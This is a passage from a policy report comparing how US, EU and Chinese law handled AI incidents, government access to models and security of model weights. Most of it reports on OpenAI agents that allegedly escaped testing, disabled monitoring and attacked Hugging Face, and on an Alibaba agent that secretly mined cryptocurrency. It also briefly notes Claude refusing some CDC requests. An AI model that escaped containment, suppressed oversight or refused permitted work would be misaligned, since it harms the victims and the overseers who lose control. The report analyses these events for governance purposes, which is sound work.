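The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California argues that OpenAI misled people by promising that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company had not built the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026)). As with investors' suits, a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue.

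The second ground, public nuisance, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, but it may be harder to prove. OpenAI could argue that its agents mainly harmed one company, which is a private matter between the two. California would presumably reply that the danger extends to anyone with a computer on the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The complaint also alleges attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

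California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from its violations. The state also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. Together they would owe $400,000 if a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $88 million if the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the attack.

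Courts have sometimes counted violations in a way that leads to large penalties. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, at $1,250 each. OpenAI's penalties under this old consumer law could therefore exceed the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.

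An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the money, but it could take many years. California's best-known public nuisance case, over lead paint in old houses, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A court can act faster if the state asks for a temporary order, but OpenAI would replace its models several times during even a three-year suit.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. That is a poor legal defence, because a company can't usually excuse its own negligence by showing that competitors were negligent too, but it is a better argument for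 applying the same rules to every lab.

Bonta's case relies partly on findings OpenAI chose to publish, such as its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing less would reduce their legal risk. California could weaken this incentive by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency, or by penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

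### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover these experiments because it exempts research and testing before release. That argument seems strong for the research model behind most of the attack, but it is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside, so this exclusion may not apply even though they reached the real world.

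The attack began about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the act's duties on general-purpose models, which also complicates any case against OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its findings and suggest improvements, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

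OpenAI also slowed down, which is a bigger sacrifice than writing a new policy document. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold until new safeguards were ready. California's complaint mentions a shorter pause in training the most capable models, from 25 September to 1 October. OpenAI announced that pause five days before it received the subpoena, so the subpoena can't have caused it, though the wider investigation may have contributed.

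It is too early to tell whether the new safeguards work. In October, more than two months after the attack, OpenAI reported that agents had disabled monitoring. Those agents may have acted before the safeguards took effect, and the report at least shows that OpenAI was finding problems. But nobody outside the company has publicly tested the safeguards.

OpenAI also responded by proposing on 21 August that SB 53 should cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and that developers should have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. The proposal defines an incident narrowly, since a model's conduct must be capable of breaching another organisation's security and compromising that organisation's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not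 the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which could be just as dangerous if the agents were trying to escape supervision. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protections for internal security controls.

The proposal would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so it serves the company's interest as well as the public's. A developer that has already paid for better monitoring has good reason to want other developers to pay for it too, and that doesn't make the proposal a bad idea.

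### How much the law compelled

The table separates the main steps that OpenAI chose to take from those that a legal duty seems to have forced on it.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Did the law compel it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces the attack | 21 July | No |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate | 29 July to 16 August | No |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report | 26 August | No |
| OpenAI discloses six more incidents | 16 September | Apparently not |
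| OpenAI pauses training | 25 September to 1 October | No |
| OpenAI answers California's subpoena | After 30 September | Yes, though California says it barely complied |
| OpenAI strengthens its safeguards | From summer onwards | Not yet; California has asked a court to order changes |

Almost everything useful that happened in the first two months was voluntary. The law may still have influenced OpenAI, because the company knew it could be sued, and legislators were asking questions by early August. A company that expects an investigation may publish its own account first. But the same steps would make sense for a company that wanted to keep its customers and staff, or was frightened by what its models had done.

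The best evidence for the view that AI is safer in a democracy is that the incident became public and a state government could sue the company over it. Without the lawsuit, people would probably still think that OpenAI had lost control 27 times. An elected official with no power over OpenAI's budget or staff could publicly dispute its account, and newspapers could report his accusations the same day.

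The case also gives the sceptics considerable support. American law did not prevent the attack, even though OpenAI is based in the state with the country's first frontier AI law and warning signs had been accumulating for weeks. OpenAI's monitoring failed at the first step, detection, and courts and newspapers can do little directly to improve that. Four months passed before anyone sued, and no court has yet imposed a sanction. If the agents had been trying to cause as much damage as possible, the lawsuit would have come far too late.

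### The same attack from Hangzhou

If a developer in Hangzhou had lost control of its agents in the same way, it might have had to tell the government within hours, whereas developers usually have 15 days under SB 53. Under rules in force since 1 November 2025, most Chinese network operators must report a cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours if it is "relatively major" or worse. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The first report must cover the damage, the likely cause and the measures taken so far, and a fuller report is due within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

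However, the Chinese rules also have thresholds. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Access to five datasets on a foreign website might well fall below these thresholds. The rules are also mainly about damage to an operator's own network, and are hard to apply when a company's software attacks someone else's network. The agents' takeover of the developer's own systems would be a better reason to report. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems, which Chinese officials would probably treat as serious.

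China has a separate set of rules, from 2021, for software flaws like the previously unknown one that OpenAI's agents exploited. The maker of a flawed product must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had reported a severe flaw it found in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry. The case gives Chinese developers a reason to inform the state early, even when others also need to know.

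None of these rules would require the developer to tell the public what its agents had done. Publishing a technical report as detailed as OpenAI's could also be risky, because under the Cybersecurity Law, state rules govern the release of information about network attacks. Officials could order the developer to stop its tests that day, and perhaps warn its competitors privately. That might be a faster correction than California has achieved, but outsiders could not confirm that it had happened.

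Whether the public found out would depend largely on the victim. Hugging Face is an American company and could disclose an attack by a Hangzhou developer's agents as freely as one by OpenAI's. Chinese media could then report what foreigners had disclosed, as they did when Kimi K3 got out of its test environment. A Chinese victim would have more reason to stay quiet, especially if officials asked it to. In 2022, a hacker offered to sell what he said were Shanghai police records on a billion people. Chinese platforms blocked searches about the leak, and the authorities never publicly confirmed it. Censors may have had a stronger motive in that case than they would over a private company's mistake, because the leak embarrassed the police.

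### An Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

China has had at least one similar but much smaller public incident. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper by Alibaba researchers from the end of December 2025, describes how an agent called ROME misbehaved during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intruder, but eventually traced the traffic to ROME. Without being asked to, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency.

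Detection worked better at Alibaba than at OpenAI, since Alibaba's own security system raised the alarm and no outside victim is known. Both companies disclosed their incidents voluntarily, but Alibaba's researchers did so in a few paragraphs of a long paper about training agents, and the international press did not report it widely until March 2026. The researchers wrote that they had added safety training and strengthened the agent's test environment in response. No regulator is known to have questioned them.

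There seems to be no public report of a Chinese developer's own agents attacking another company on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese models have been weaker at hacking, which alone could explain this. Chinese developers may also have had such incidents and reported them only to the state, or to nobody. Even in San Francisco, most of the incidents that OpenAI admitted to investigators had not become public, so the lack of public reports about Chinese developers is probably weak evidence that they had no such incidents.

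## Government access to models and data

If a Chinese developer reported a rogue agent only to the state, officials would know far more about its models than the public would. American officials sometimes have the same advantage, and whether it makes AI safer depends on why they want access. A government can test a model for dangers, buy and use it like any other customer, or compel the developer to hand over the model, its users' data or technical help. Testing can lead a developer to fix a dangerous model. Purchases and compelled access serve the government's own purposes, which are often legitimate, but they can also make it easier for a state to spy on people or use force carelessly.

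### Testing before release

CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, gets access to models through agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

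Developers often give the testers a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none. Testing this version shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or jailbreaking it.

The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements", but no duty to submit a model, postpone a launch or fix what the testers find. CAISI therefore seems to lack the kind of legal right to evaluate models that the European Commission has. Developers still have good reasons to act on CAISI's findings. In 2025, it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computers the agent was using. OpenAI faced no sanction or threat of one, and said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

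Through testing, the government also learns what a model could do for it. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part and that the agreements allow classified work. A test of whether a model can hack a power station is useful both to people who defend American power stations and to people whose job is to hack foreign ones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned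 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The ban was only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. The surveillance argument has some force, because American agencies can already buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. A capable model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals, possibly without breaking any law.

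On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

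Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memo had justified the decision, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

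Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and the courts ruled in opposite ways. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. That was 17 days after it sued. On 27 August she decided most of the case in its favour, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its original theory, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during an operation. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company to supply honest updates. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still buy its AI from another company.

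In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation and worried about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during an operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

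A model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that the court would agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

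The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's own *2028* paper, published five days before the appeals court heard the case, calls for democratically elected governments to be responsible for the rules on AI. That is hard to reconcile with a company limiting what an elected government may lawfully do. Anthropic could reply that declining a job isn't the same as governing, and that Congress could settle both questions with a statute.

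The dispute counts against the claim that democracies make developers more careful, because Anthropic's own elected government pressed it to remove restrictions. The company could refuse because it had rights that courts would enforce, though it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal may have changed little for the military. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, and Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

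### What American law can compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he legally could have. The table compares the act with two surveillance powers that could apply to an AI developer.

| Power | What the government can demand | Who approves the demand | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders; information about the business | The president or an authorised department | Refuse and defend itself in court, or sue |
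| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Help in collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | Senior officials; a secret court reviews the programme each year, but not each target | Challenge the order in the secret court |
| National security letter | Users' names, addresses and billing records, but not their messages | A senior FBI official | Ask an ordinary court to set aside the letter or its gag order |

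President Biden's 2023 order on safety tests relied on the power to collect information from industry under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. It is much less clear whether the government could use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude on terms the company rejects. The act's regulations let a company turn down an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms and that it sells no unrestricted Claude. The government would presumably answer that an emergency power is worthless if suppliers can avoid it through their own terms of sale.

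In 2016, a dispute between the FBI and Apple came close to settling how far the government can force programmers to work for it. The FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple publicly refused, and the FBI dropped the matter after an outside firm got into the phone.

Section 702 matters more to ordinary users outside the United States. It lets American agencies target foreigners abroad for foreign intelligence without an individual warrant, and the agencies can probably compel help from a developer that stores conversations. A Brazilian official who discusses trade talks with an American chatbot therefore has much weaker protection than an American would. The contract terms that Anthropic fought for don't help him either, because their ban on mass surveillance covers only Americans.

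Companies can fight these orders, but mostly in secret. In 2007, Yahoo refused to obey one issued under an earlier version of the law. The government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost the case in 2008. The public did not see the main documents until 2014.

None of these powers seems designed to obtain a model's weights, although a determined president might try to use the Defense Production Act to get them. The government can also apply pressure indirectly, through measures such as the supply-chain label or the export controls it put on Mythos. A company can challenge these measures in open court, but it may lose customers long before it wins.

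### Articles 7 and 14

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is usually cited as evidence that Chinese companies must do whatever the state's intelligence agencies ask. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they know of it secret. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies "may require" the organisations and citizens concerned to give "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "require", *yaoqiu*, can also mean "request".

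Many Western officials and analysts read this as a general duty to obey. Murray Scot Tanner argued for this reading early, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017). The duty covers every company, and the law neither gives an explicit right to refuse nor requires a judge's approval. Article 28 lets the police detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, or longer if they have committed a crime. On this reading, an agency could order the Hangzhou developer to hand over Heron's weights.

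Others read the law more narrowly, taking "in accordance with the law" to mean that agencies can demand only what some other law authorises. Article 8 also requires the agencies to protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 28 punishes obstruction, which may not include simply refusing to help. Huawei's lawyers made similar arguments in 2018, when American regulators worried that the Chinese state could make the company plant backdoors in its equipment.

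The narrow reading is defensible, but it protects a company only if a court will enforce it. No Chinese company is publicly known to have relied on it to defeat an intelligence agency's demand. The law gives a right to complain about agencies that abuse their powers, but the statute on suing the government excludes acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

The law's wording may matter less than both sides assume, as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024). An older case supports him. In 2004, thirteen years before the law, Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities account information about the journalist Shi Tao, which a court used to sentence him to ten years in prison for sending a Party document abroad. Yahoo later spent months fighting an American surveillance order, but it apparently put up no comparable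 fight in China.

### Influence without a legal order

The Chinese state can also influence a developer from the inside. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members, and company law requires businesses to support its activities. By official figures, about 73 percent of private companies had one at the end of 2017, so all the main AI developers probably do. Little is known about what these organisations do inside AI laboratories. Some may only run study sessions, while others may include senior managers who decide what the company builds.

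Some state shareholdings are well documented. In 2021 a company linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Z.ai has raised money from several city governments' investment funds, including Hangzhou's. A director can ask for information that an outside official would have to demand, but there is no public evidence that a state-appointed director has asked for a model.

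Officials also give informal instructions. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal secrets. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model. Both reports rely on anonymous sources. If they are right, the state can, without citing any law, influence where researchers travel and which chips a developer tries.

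Procurement records can prove that a military uses a model, but not that the developer helped. Anthropic states that the Chinese military is procuring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. Reuters found DeepSeek named in Chinese military tenders in 2025, and the state arms maker Norinco has unveiled a military vehicle that uses it. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military can run its models without asking the company. Chinese military researchers built a tool on Meta's Llama model in the same way, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

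In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis, and the department did not publish detailed evidence.

Chinese companies sometimes resist government requests for data. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. Their resistance did not last. In 2020 regulators halted Ant's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, and they later pushed its credit-data business into a joint venture with state-owned shareholders. The loan data had commercial value but no obvious military use, so a refusal to hand over a frontier model would probably be harder to sustain.

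### The European exclusion for national security

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It does apply to a system that the police also use against ordinary crime, and to a general-purpose model that Mistral sells to civilians, even if the French army is another customer. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. The act would not settle a disagreement between a developer and an army about autonomous weapons, like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

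The exclusion follows from the EU's treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Powers to compel companies therefore differ from country to country. In France, the prime minister authorises intelligence surveillance after an independent commission gives its opinion, and the country's highest administrative court can review it. A 2023 law widened the French government's power to requisition people, goods and services when the country faces serious threats. Nobody has tested whether that power covers a model's weights.

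European courts do limit these powers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU privacy law applies even when a government cites national security to order private companies to keep or hand over data. A government may order companies to retain everyone's communications records only when it faces a serious threat, and only for a limited period and under independent review.

Even so, European democracies have abused surveillance technology. Polish authorities under the previous government used the Pegasus spyware against opposition politicians, and Pegasus also infected the phones of journalists in Hungary. In Poland, correction came years after the spying, when voters removed that government in 2023 and parliament opened an inquiry.

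### Who would hear of a breakthrough first

Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos before an American one did, the Communist Party "would have had first access" to it. Mythos can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help, so an intelligence agency with early access could have broken into foreign systems before their owners knew of the danger.

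The prediction is plausible because Chinese companies already have to report flaws in their own software to the state, and a developer that relies on state investors and permits would have little reason to hide a breakthrough from the state. But it is an inference, since no public evidence shows that the Party has gained access to a frontier model before its release. When a developer posts its weights on launch day, foreign defenders get the model at the same time as most of the developer's own government. That protection is shrinking as Chinese companies keep more of their best models closed.

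Anthropic also briefed senior U.S. officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By April, press reports indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had started to deploy the model. During this time, the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk.

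A closer parallel came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI revealed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Three days earlier, federal agencies had announced that American companies had made such discoveries, without naming them.

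The public still doesn't know which algorithms are weak. The companies will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how long the government had the information to itself. Secrecy is defensible because a published attack would help criminals before anyone could replace the weak cryptography. The companies also supported the government's public call to move to safer standards, which helps foreign users as well as Americans.

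But the NSA's two jobs conflict in a case like this. It protects American networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired weaknesses help it do that. It used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company in 2017. By then someone had stolen the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the tool later helped the WannaCry malware spread through hospitals and businesses around the world. A foreign government could reasonably view the cryptography findings much as Anthropic views a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

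The main difference between the United States and China is what a developer can do after the government learns of its discovery. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, published its reasons and within weeks persuaded a judge to block the government's retaliation. No Chinese frontier developer is known to have done any of these things. The duty of secrecy in China's National Intelligence Law could make it an offence even to reveal what an agency had asked for.

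American developers' freedom to speak also has limits. Surveillance orders usually come with secrecy rules, and the government influenced what the cryptography statement revealed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the administration coordinating to calm fears about encryption. Reporters could at least question the official account. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile an NSA warning of "a significant threat" with a statement the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

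The practical value of the right to refuse also depends on the consequences of refusing. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that September's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a developer could still refuse and sue, but its directors would have to weigh billions of dollars in lost sales against keeping a restriction that a competitor might immediately drop.

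## Security against theft and leaks

A developer can refuse to give its model to a government, but it has no say when someone steals the weights, the parameters a model learns in training. A thief can run the copy without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't fix that copy or shut it down. The developer is still bound by its home country's law, but that law does little to restrain a thief abroad.

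Stolen weights are also cheap to use, so a criminal group could easily afford to run a model whose training it could never fund. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of generating text with a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Some of the security barriers that protect a model from thieves also make it harder for an AI agent to leave its test environment.

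### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribery and military takeover. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a required measure |
|---|---|---|
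| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff members' own devices |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
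| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The third level requires two independent layers of security, the fourth four and the fifth eight, because states know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Spending more on one kind of defence doesn't make up for neglecting another, since even excellent encryption won't stop an employee who has taken a bribe.

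The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about five and a half years if only one gigabyte could leave each day. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits would also obstruct legitimate work, and even more about the top security levels. Some thought the third level was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

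RAND concluded in 2024 that the fifth level was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier developers and government partners, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. A law requiring the fifth level now would therefore have little effect for some time.

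A developer's own government can also steal from it. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker, but warns that companies will find security much harder where intelligence services use state power for operations at home. This warning applies to China, where the law requires companies to assist intelligence work. American companies have some reason to worry too, because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had tapped links between Google's data centres abroad.

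Outsiders can't tell which of RAND's security levels each developer has reached. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Any developer that allows this hasn't reached even the second level.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, but sets no minimum level of security. According to the text on AGORA, the developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the full version for five years.

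Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), preferred New York's RAISE Act as it stood before the governor's amendments, because it required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections.

Developers sometimes loosen their security promises. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the model so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. SB 53 would allow the same change today if the company explained it publicly.

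The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure that holds them. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also state which attackers they aim to stop, including at least their own staff and outsiders who don't work for a state. That minimum is close to RAND's third security level. Signatories must also keep a register of the devices that store weights, check the backgrounds of people with access and have outsiders test their defences. Developers mostly decide for themselves how far to defend against foreign intelligence services.

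China regulates the security of computer systems in general. Under its Cybersecurity Law, operators grade their systems from one to five by how much damage a failure would do to the public and the state. They must register systems in the second grade or above with the police and have those in the third grade tested every year. The Data Security Law adds duties for "important data", including regular risk assessments. Neither law mentions model weights, so these added duties apply to weights only if officials classify them as important data. The developer must decide which precautions a model needs beyond those for an ordinary database.

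The rules differ most over reporting a theft. Suppose foreign spies copy the weights of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, and use them quietly. In California, the developer would not have to tell the state, because SB 53 requires a report of a theft only if it results in death or injury. A signatory of the EU code would have five days to tell the AI Office. The Hangzhou company might have four hours to tell the internet regulator if officials counted the value of the weights as a large enough direct loss. A company listed on an American stock exchange, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would normally have to tell investors within four business days of concluding that the theft was material.

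Publishing the details of a developer's security is a poor way to check it, because those details also help attackers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should examine confidential information and publish only what outsiders can safely know. They point out that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. China's system, in which the police supervise private testing, has an advantage over California's reliance on published promises, but it also lets the state learn where a developer's defences are weakest.

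### Known thefts and break-ins

The best-documented theft from an American frontier developer involved chip technology rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he wanted the material to build a start-up in China.

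In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, which also reports the finding. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years.

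Ding, a feeble thief, took files from Google for almost a year, which reflects poorly on the company's controls at the time. The ruling is evidence that American judges don't automatically accept the government's claims about Chinese espionage, though such a light sentence may not deter the next thief. In October the government found another way to punish those involved, imposing sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

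In the second American case, prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and plugged it in behind a television in an executive conference room. It stayed there for several days until it was found on 30 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to* (2026), prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers say he planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and then return. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty, faces no espionage charge and goes on trial on 20 January 2027. OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data.

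A recorder can capture ideas about how a model is built, though not the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in one brief conversation. A rival could use a leaked insight to build a dangerous model of its own. SB 53's security clause covers only weights, not this know-how.

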